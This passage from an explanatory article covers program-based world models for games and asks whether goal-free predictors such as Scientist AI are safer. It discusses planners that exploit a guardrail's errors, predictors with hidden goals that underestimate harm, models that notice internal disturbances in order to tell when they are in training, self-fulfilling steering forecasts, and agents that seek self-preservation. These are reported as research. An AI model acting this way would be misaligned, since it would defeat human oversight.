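Suppose the player's horizontal speed can be −2, 0 or 2. One program sets it to −2 when the player presses "left", and another sets it to 0 when the player touches a wall. Each gives its own value a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05. If the player presses "left" at a wall and the weights are 1 and 2, the products are:

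| Speed | "Left" program | Wall program, squared | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.9 | 0.0025 | 0.00225 | 5% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0405 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.000125 | 0.3% |

With equal weights, −2 and 0 would tie at 49% each. Away from the wall, the wall program makes all three speeds equally likely, so it doesn't affect the result, and −2 gets 90%.

The system fits the weights to make the recorded frames as probable as possible, then deletes programs with a weight below 0.01. As the agent plays, the system adds programs and refits the weights. None of this uses the reward, so the model is separate from the agent in training, although the agent's goal influences which frames it collects.

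Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on two Atari games. In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's when one side reaches 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, any positive score means that the player reached the first key, which takes at least 100 actions. They also built a variant of each game with the same kinds of objects in new arrangements and gave no demonstration of it:

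| Agent | Pong | Pong variant | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder with the same planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method without a world model. WorldCoder also has a language model write the world model, but as a single program. For Montezuma's Revenge, WorldCoder produced fewer than 100 lines, and its model let the player fly around the room. PoE-World produced more than 4,000 lines, including rules for platforms and ladders. Both used the same planner, so this is fairly direct evidence that many small programs can work better than a single program.

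The scores of 100 overstate how reliably the agent succeeds. The planner is partly random, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues counted repeated runs with the same model as part of training. The agent reached the key in five of nine individual attempts at the original game and four of nine at the variant. In Pong, it still lost heavily, and PPO overtook it after more than a million steps.

The forecasts are also rough. On random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, the model predicted all the objects in the next frame correctly 31% of the time and individual attributes of moving objects 76% of the time. The system learns rules that exclude impossible scenes, such as a player standing inside a platform. Without those rules, successes fell from five to two out of nine but whole-frame accuracy barely changed (30%), which is another case of objective mismatch.

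PoE-World also starts with a lot of help. It gets the objects' positions from OCAtari, a program that reads them from the game's memory, rather than learning from pixels. The researchers had to repair OCAtari by hand for each game. They also wrote a function that detects when objects touch, ten modules that prompt the language model about different kinds of change, and the planner. The language model may also bring some knowledge of video games from its training.

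### Learning from one life

Atari games are fairly predictable, and the demonstration given to PoE-World includes the main mechanics. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad et al., 2025) removes some of this help. Its system, OneLife, learns the rules of a version of Crafter in which zombies chase the player partly at random. It has a single episode to learn from, with no demonstration, reward or goal. An agent that acts at random dies too soon to discover much, so a language model explores instead, instructed to find out how the world works.

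OneLife's programs are *laws*, each with a condition and an effect. When the player steps right and a zombie steps left, the laws for their movement apply, but the law for the player's inventory doesn't. The system combines the laws in a weighted product, as PoE-World does, but leaves out those whose conditions aren't met. Programs that don't apply have no effect on PoE-World's forecast either, so the main benefit of leaving them out is less computation. The language model can also propose laws for any transition it observes, and Khan and colleagues didn't write a separate module for each kind of change. The model breaks a fight into small laws, such as one for the player's loss of health and another for the zombie's movement.

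Even a perfect model can't predict exactly where a zombie will step. Khan and colleagues therefore test whether a model ranks the true next state above false ones, some of which break the game's rules. The score is 1 if the true state comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. OneLife beat a strong baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios. It had learned without a goal, but its imagined rollouts could also identify the better of several strategies for reaching one. That is some evidence of separation in content, because the model worked for plans that had played no part in its training.

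Both systems assume that, given the past, each attribute changes independently of the others. Suppose a zombie's blow lands half the time, and when it does, it reduces the player's health and knocks the player back. The two effects should occur together with probability 0.5. A model that treats them as independent assigns this a probability of only 0.25, and assigns 0.5 to outcomes in which just one of them happens. Checking each attribute separately doesn't reveal such errors, but they can mislead a planner.

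OneLife also needs more information about the current state than PoE-World does. Khan and colleagues rewrote Crafter to provide the complete state as structured text, which is far more than a camera in a kitchen would provide.

### Neural parts and programs compared

No experiment here tests the neural and programmatic models on the same task, so any comparison has to be indirect.

Programs seem easier to reuse. PoE-World's rules refer to players, ladders and skulls, which mean the same thing in a new level, so the rules worked almost as often in the variant of Montezuma's Revenge as in the original. BRICKS-WM's four numbers have no meaning outside the model that learned them, so a new agent has to learn how to use them and may need an adapter. But PoE-World would still need new rules for a level with a new kind of object.

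Accuracy depends partly on the amount of data. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that Diamond, a neural world model for Atari, sometimes predicted that the player would walk through walls even after almost 100 hours of training. PoE-World learned the limits on the player's movement from less than a minute of play and some practice. However, its programs only approximate complicated motion. For instance, they predict a generic downward path instead of reproducing the physics of a landing. A neural network trained on enough recordings can fit movements that are hard to describe in a few lines of code.

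Neural parts currently cover a wider range of worlds because they can learn from images. They have been used to control running bodies and to act in simulated kitchens, although the kitchen system needed a pretrained component to find the objects. The programs have worked in games whose internal state the researchers could read. Sebastián and colleagues' graph worked on real robots, but engineers supplied the physics and the robots had their own sensors and estimators.

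Programs are also easier to inspect, but not always easy to correct. PoE-World asks the language model for several possible reasons for each change. If the player climbs while touching both a ladder and an unidentified object, one program may attribute the speed to the ladder and another to the object. Suppose PoE-World keeps both programs with equal weights, and ladders are slower in a new level. If an engineer corrects only the ladder program, the two programs will disagree, and the old and new speeds will be equally likely, as with the player at the wall.

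## Is a world model without an agent safer?

Some safety researchers favor separating a world model from its agent because they hope a system that only predicts could supply much of the knowledge a capable agent would, without having a motive to misuse it. Whatever its goal, an agent can usually do better by gaining resources and staying switched on, so a very capable agent could come into conflict with people even if its goal sounds harmless.

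The corridor's transition table is safe for three reasons. It has no goal, anyone can read it, and it has no effect until someone looks up an entry and acts on it. A model with enough chemistry in it to design new medicines might have only one of these properties, and each depends on a different kind of separation:

| Why the model might be safe | Separation it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
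| It has no goals | In training, because both reward and imitation can instil goals | The person or program that uses it may have dangerous goals |
| People can inspect it | In interface, with contents that people can read | A readable model can still contain the recipe for a poison |
| People restrict its use | In interface, so that a check can come between forecast and action, and in content, so that the forecasts hold for whatever an agent tries | Someone can remove the check |

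### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio leads the best-known attempt to build a powerful predictor without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, called *Scientist AI*. Its world model generates theories that could explain the observed data, and its *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts work with explicit probabilities, because a system that relies on its single best theory can be badly overconfident.

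Suppose a cleaning robot plans to mix two fluids. One theory, with probability 0.9, implies that the mixture is harmless. A rival theory, with probability 0.1, implies that it gives off toxic gas half the time. The risk is zero under the more probable theory, but averaging over both gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. If the owner tolerates a risk of at most 1%, the robot shouldn't mix the fluids. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to serve as this kind of *guardrail*, estimating the risk of harm from an agent's proposed action and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

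Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a revised design. A *Predictor* takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and returns the probability that the statement is true. It should approximate

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where $P_0$ is the probability before any evidence and $D_n$ is a fixed dataset. An *Explainer* can propose intermediate statements, such as possible causes, which the Predictor evaluates on the way to an answer. Ordinary program code, the *scaffold*, decides what to do with the answer. An engineer could enter "the robot steps right from cell 3" as the context and "it reaches cell 4" as the statement, so the design is separate in interface.

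Language models learn by imitating human text, and Bengio and colleagues suspect that the models also pick up human drives such as self-preservation this way. The Predictor's dataset therefore records who said what. If a tenant writes "the lift is safe", the dataset contains only the fact that the tenant wrote it. The tenant might have written it because the lift is safe or because they want to sublet the flat, so the Predictor has to estimate whether the lift is safe. The paper specifies what converting the data into this form has to achieve but doesn't provide an algorithm for it.

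Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it never favours a Predictor because of what its answers bring about. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a World Cup footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the game. Training that graded forecasts by how they turned out after release could encourage similar behaviour. This condition is stricter than separation in training. DreamerV3's world model learns only from prediction errors but fails the condition because its forecasts shape the policy that collects its next recordings.

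The Predictor also checks its own answers. The scaffold asks how likely harm is if it releases an answer ($p_1$) and if it doesn't ($p_0$), and withholds the answer if

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing that figure would cause harm. If the chance of harm without an answer is 1%, the left side is about 3.7, so any threshold $\alpha$ below this value blocks the answer.

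### How rare are dangerous predictors?

Training could still produce a predictor with hidden goals by accident. Bengio (2025) argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that this is very unlikely. In the board game Go, if only one move in a hundred is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability $0.01^{100} = 10^{-200}$. Manipulating people into a disaster would also take a long series of well-chosen outputs, so predictors that do it should be a tiny share of all possible predictors.

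Rarity isn't enough, though. Winning Go programs are just as rare, and training finds them because it rewards winning. The 2026 paper therefore uses two factors:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and $C$ limits how much training can multiply that share. If $R$ is one in a trillion and $C$ is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If $C$ is a trillion, the bound is 1, so it doesn't rule out any probability.

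The theorem doesn't show that $C$ is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that it is, because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards harm. But a network that has to predict human planners might develop a planner of its own, with hidden goals that could influence its answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions, which would raise its loss. The increase could be slight, though, if few of the training questions concern the harm in question.

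The bound covers only disasters that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. It does not cover honest mistakes, misuse or agents built on top of the Predictor. It also measures danger by what the data imply, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, both the measure and an honest Predictor will miss it.

So far, the argument that a model without goals is safer is mathematical. V-JEPA 2-AC shows that a model can learn to make useful forecasts without reward or imitation. But nobody would expect a model that predicts gripper movements to develop a secret plan, so its good behaviour hardly tests the argument.

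### A proof about the model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) keeps the agent but restricts what it may do. It combines a world model with a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable outcomes, and a *verifier*, which checks whether the agent meets the specification in the model. Dalrymple directs a programme on this idea at ARIA, a British research funding agency. ARIA describes the output as a *proof certificate*, an argument about the controller and the world model together that a computer can check efficiently.

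Suppose the specification requires the corridor robot to get from cell 1 to cell 5 within ten attempts at least 99% of the time. This takes four successful steps. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, "always go right" meets the deadline 99.9% of the time, so it passes. If someone then polishes the floor, the certificate is still a correct proof about the old table, but the robot's true probability of meeting the deadline drops to 83%.

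The agent's motives don't matter here, but the model has to be accurate for anything the agent might do. Even experts who write the model by hand find this hard. One robot-arm handover in Sebastián and colleagues' tests failed because the hand-written model left out a motor limit.

The programme changed course in November 2025, when ARIA (2025) announced that it would broaden its mathematical toolkit instead of funding specialised AI systems to use it, because general AI models had improved faster than expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* now describes an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the £59 million programme aims to have such agents model and verify critical systems.

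Agents would therefore help write the models and proofs that keep other systems safe. A simple checking program can reject a faulty proof regardless of who wrote it, so this is less circular than it sounds. But the checker can't detect a mistake in the world model.

### A model that people can read

*Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025) proposes learning a world model with no agent attached, which people could study like a huge program. The model should contain enough knowledge to solve problems such as aligning more advanced AI.

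Ruthenis proposes compression as the method. A program that shrinks a large and varied dataset as far as possible has to exploit the regularities in it. Ruthenis would measure the length of the result in a language people understand, such as Python. A neural network would be very long in Python because it needs a separate entry for every parameter. The shortest description should instead be a hierarchy of definitions, each simple for someone who understands the earlier ones.

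Ruthenis divides the work into three problems:

| Problem | What a solution has to do | State of the work in 2025, according to Ruthenis |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction-learning | Find the larger thing that a set of details makes up, such as the cell that certain molecules form | Well-developed theory |
| "Truesight" | Recognise the same thing when different details make it up, as when a pattern drifts across a screen | A solid concept, but no formal definition |
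| Dataset assembly | Group data into examples of the same kind of thing | Preliminary ideas |

The process needs many examples of lifts to learn what a lift is, but it has to recognise lifts to collect those examples. PoE-World avoided this problem because another program supplied the objects' positions. Its readable rules are evidence that the approach can work in a simple game, but not that anyone can find the objects in raw data.

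The plan also assumes that the world's structure makes the readable description the shortest one. Locatello and colleagues' theorem implies that, without such an assumption, many descriptions could fit the data equally well. Ruthenis points out that people can understand their own models of the world, which suggests that readable models are at least possible.

Ruthenis admits that safety is also a difficult problem. The search for a powerful model must not develop goals of its own, and the finished model must not generate simulated agents that are dangerous. If this proves harder than expected, Ruthenis may scale back the project.

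### From predicting moves to making them

A model that predicts good Go moves becomes a player once someone carries out the moves. A few lines of code could repeatedly query the model for the move most likely to win and play it. The whole system would then pursue victory, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

Bengio accepts this and plans to use it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in April 2026, he said that he could have communicated the idea better and that he had focused heavily on predictors without agency. LawZero's next step after the guardrail is to build an agent from the Predictor. The system would estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. If a robot's direct route had an 80% chance of delivering a parcel without hurting anyone and a longer route had an 85% chance, the robot would take the longer route.

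In this version, the system does have goals, but people write them down where they can check them. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the ways a system can act. The paper's design limits goal-directedness and affordances, and an agent built from the Predictor would have more of both.

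Bengio told Wiblin that the same kind of mathematics can provide guarantees for the agent. The 2026 paper doesn't cover such agents, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists them as current research.

A planner searching for the best action can also find harmful plans that the Predictor mistakenly rates as safe. Suppose the Predictor makes this mistake for one harmful plan in 10,000. If a planner considers 100,000 harmful plans that would achieve its goal, about ten will pass the check. The Doom controller exploited its model's errors in much the same way. In his 2025 talk, Bengio acknowledged that designers would have to stop agents from attacking the guardrail like this.

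### Learning causes without acting

A system that only observes may not learn what actions cause. For example, the recordings of the lift operator couldn't show whether her button opened the doors.

Bengio compares the Predictor to a theoretical scientist, who studies experimental data but doesn't plan experiments. Other people's experiments can answer many causal questions. When they leave a question open, an honest Predictor should give each explanation a substantial probability, and a cautious guardrail would block the button if either explanation made pressing it dangerous. The missing knowledge would make the system less useful, but not necessarily less safe.

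The Predictor could also help people choose new experiments. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that probabilistic forecasts are enough for this, without a reinforcement learning agent. In the 2026 design, the results could enter the dataset for a later training run. But the Predictor would learn from each experiment only in that run, whereas an agent could try the button and learn at once. Someone also has to weigh what an experiment might reveal against the harm it might do, which is the dual control problem again.

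### What the answers leave out

A model may contain information that its answers don't reveal. Suppose a model is trained on answers written by people to answer questions about a storeroom from camera footage. A thief then swaps a parcel for an identical-looking empty box. The model's internal state may reflect the swap, but someone watching the footage would still say the parcel was there. A model that reports its internal information and a model that predicts what a person would say can fit the training answers equally well. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues named the problem of extracting the internal information *eliciting latent knowledge*. *Represented but misread* (2026) investigates the related question of how later stages of training affect the match between a current language model's answers and what its internal activity represents.

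Bengio claims to need only a partial solution. He treats the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". He argues that with enough data and computing power, its confident answers will be correct, although it may answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth. That is enough for a guardrail that blocks every action unless the Predictor is confident that the risk is low. Future harm is rarely certain either way, so the Predictor classifies a statement about its probability, such as "the data put the risk below 1%". That statement is either true or false, even if it is hard to calculate which.

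The 2026 paper proves a version of this, but it assumes much of what the proof needs. If the Predictor approaches the correct probabilities on almost all the questions it will receive, confident errors must become rare among those questions. They may still be common among the unusual questions that a planner constructs. The argument also requires statements about harm to keep their ordinary meaning inside the system. When an audience member asked Bengio which part might prove hardest, he said that these meanings could drift.

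Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could contain beliefs it can't put into words. They argue that a network using such beliefs to cause harm would still have to give a consistent pattern of wrong answers, so this case also depends on the bound and its unproven $C$.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Some forecasts change what they predict. Bengio and colleagues imagine a value that moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. A predictor releases a forecast of the chance that the next step is to the right. The actual chance equals that forecast, but never goes below 25% or above 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor that gives 75% when the value is below 5 and 25% when it is above 5 makes no errors, yet it steers the value towards 5.

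Accuracy alone can't rule this out, but consequence invariance can. Left and right are interchangeable in the example, so a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

$$Q(\text{right} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{right} \mid -z)$$

where $z$ is the present value. If the forecast is 75% at 3, it must be 25% at −3, but steering towards 5 takes 75% at both. The condition still allows steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. It also has less force in situations without such a neat symmetry.

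Suppose people would buy up a shop's flour if they saw a forecast that it will run out, but not otherwise. A forecast that the flour will run out would then come true, and so would a forecast that it won't. The 2025 paper suggests making forecasts for an imagined world that the AI doesn't affect, but these can be wrong once people react to them. In the 2026 design, the Predictor works out what would follow from each possible forecast. If more than one would come true, the scaffold chooses between them by written rules.

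As *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out, the problem of choosing which forecast to release then arises in the scaffold rather than the Predictor. Whoever writes the scaffold's rules helps decide, for example, whether a shop runs out of flour, so the released forecast can't be neutral even if the Predictor has no preference.

### Do predictive guardrails work?

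There is more direct evidence about restricted use, and it is mixed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested agents built from ordinary language models, not Scientist AI. Each model also predicted the consequences of its own proposed actions, and the strictest guardrail sent risky actions back for revision. The table shows results without and with this guardrail:

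| Model | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion score, digital tasks | Confirmed safe successes, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guardrail improved every safety score on the digital tasks, but in the simulated household only Gemini had more safe successes with it. The guardrail also used about six times as many tokens on the digital tasks and three times as many in the household.

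Zhao and colleagues found that risk forecasts became less reliable over longer horizons, which matters because some harm appears only after many steps. Some of the safety gains remained when the researchers corrupted the forecasts, so the agents may have benefited partly from having to reconsider, regardless of the forecast. Even when the researchers had verified the forecast for a single action, agents broke safety rules later in the task. A better Predictor might therefore not be enough. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly treats Scientist AI as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls.

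LawZero doesn't appear to have published a test of a trained Predictor. In one experiment, it disturbed the internal activity of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could identify which sentence the disturbance had affected, often with perfect accuracy. Training sometimes involves similar disturbances, so a model might use them to tell when it is in training. This possibility is a reason to be careful about tests of honesty, but the experiment isn't evidence about the Predictor.

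### Can predictors compete with agents?

Companies may choose agents even if predictors are safer, because agents can do the work customers want. Companies could attach a guardrail to the agents they already sell instead of replacing them. Bengio also thinks a system trained to work out what is true could be more capable. Wiblin doubted this, because if it were true, companies would presumably already be investing in the approach. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current methods.

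Critics also worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late. According to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, while a full-scale model would cost billions. Adnkronos' *LawZero receives a commitment of up to $300M in joint funding* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany have since promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

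Even a working guardrail protects people only while it stays in place. Bengio told Wiblin that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail, or tell an AI to fend for itself. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than an accidental loss of control. He therefore wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another.
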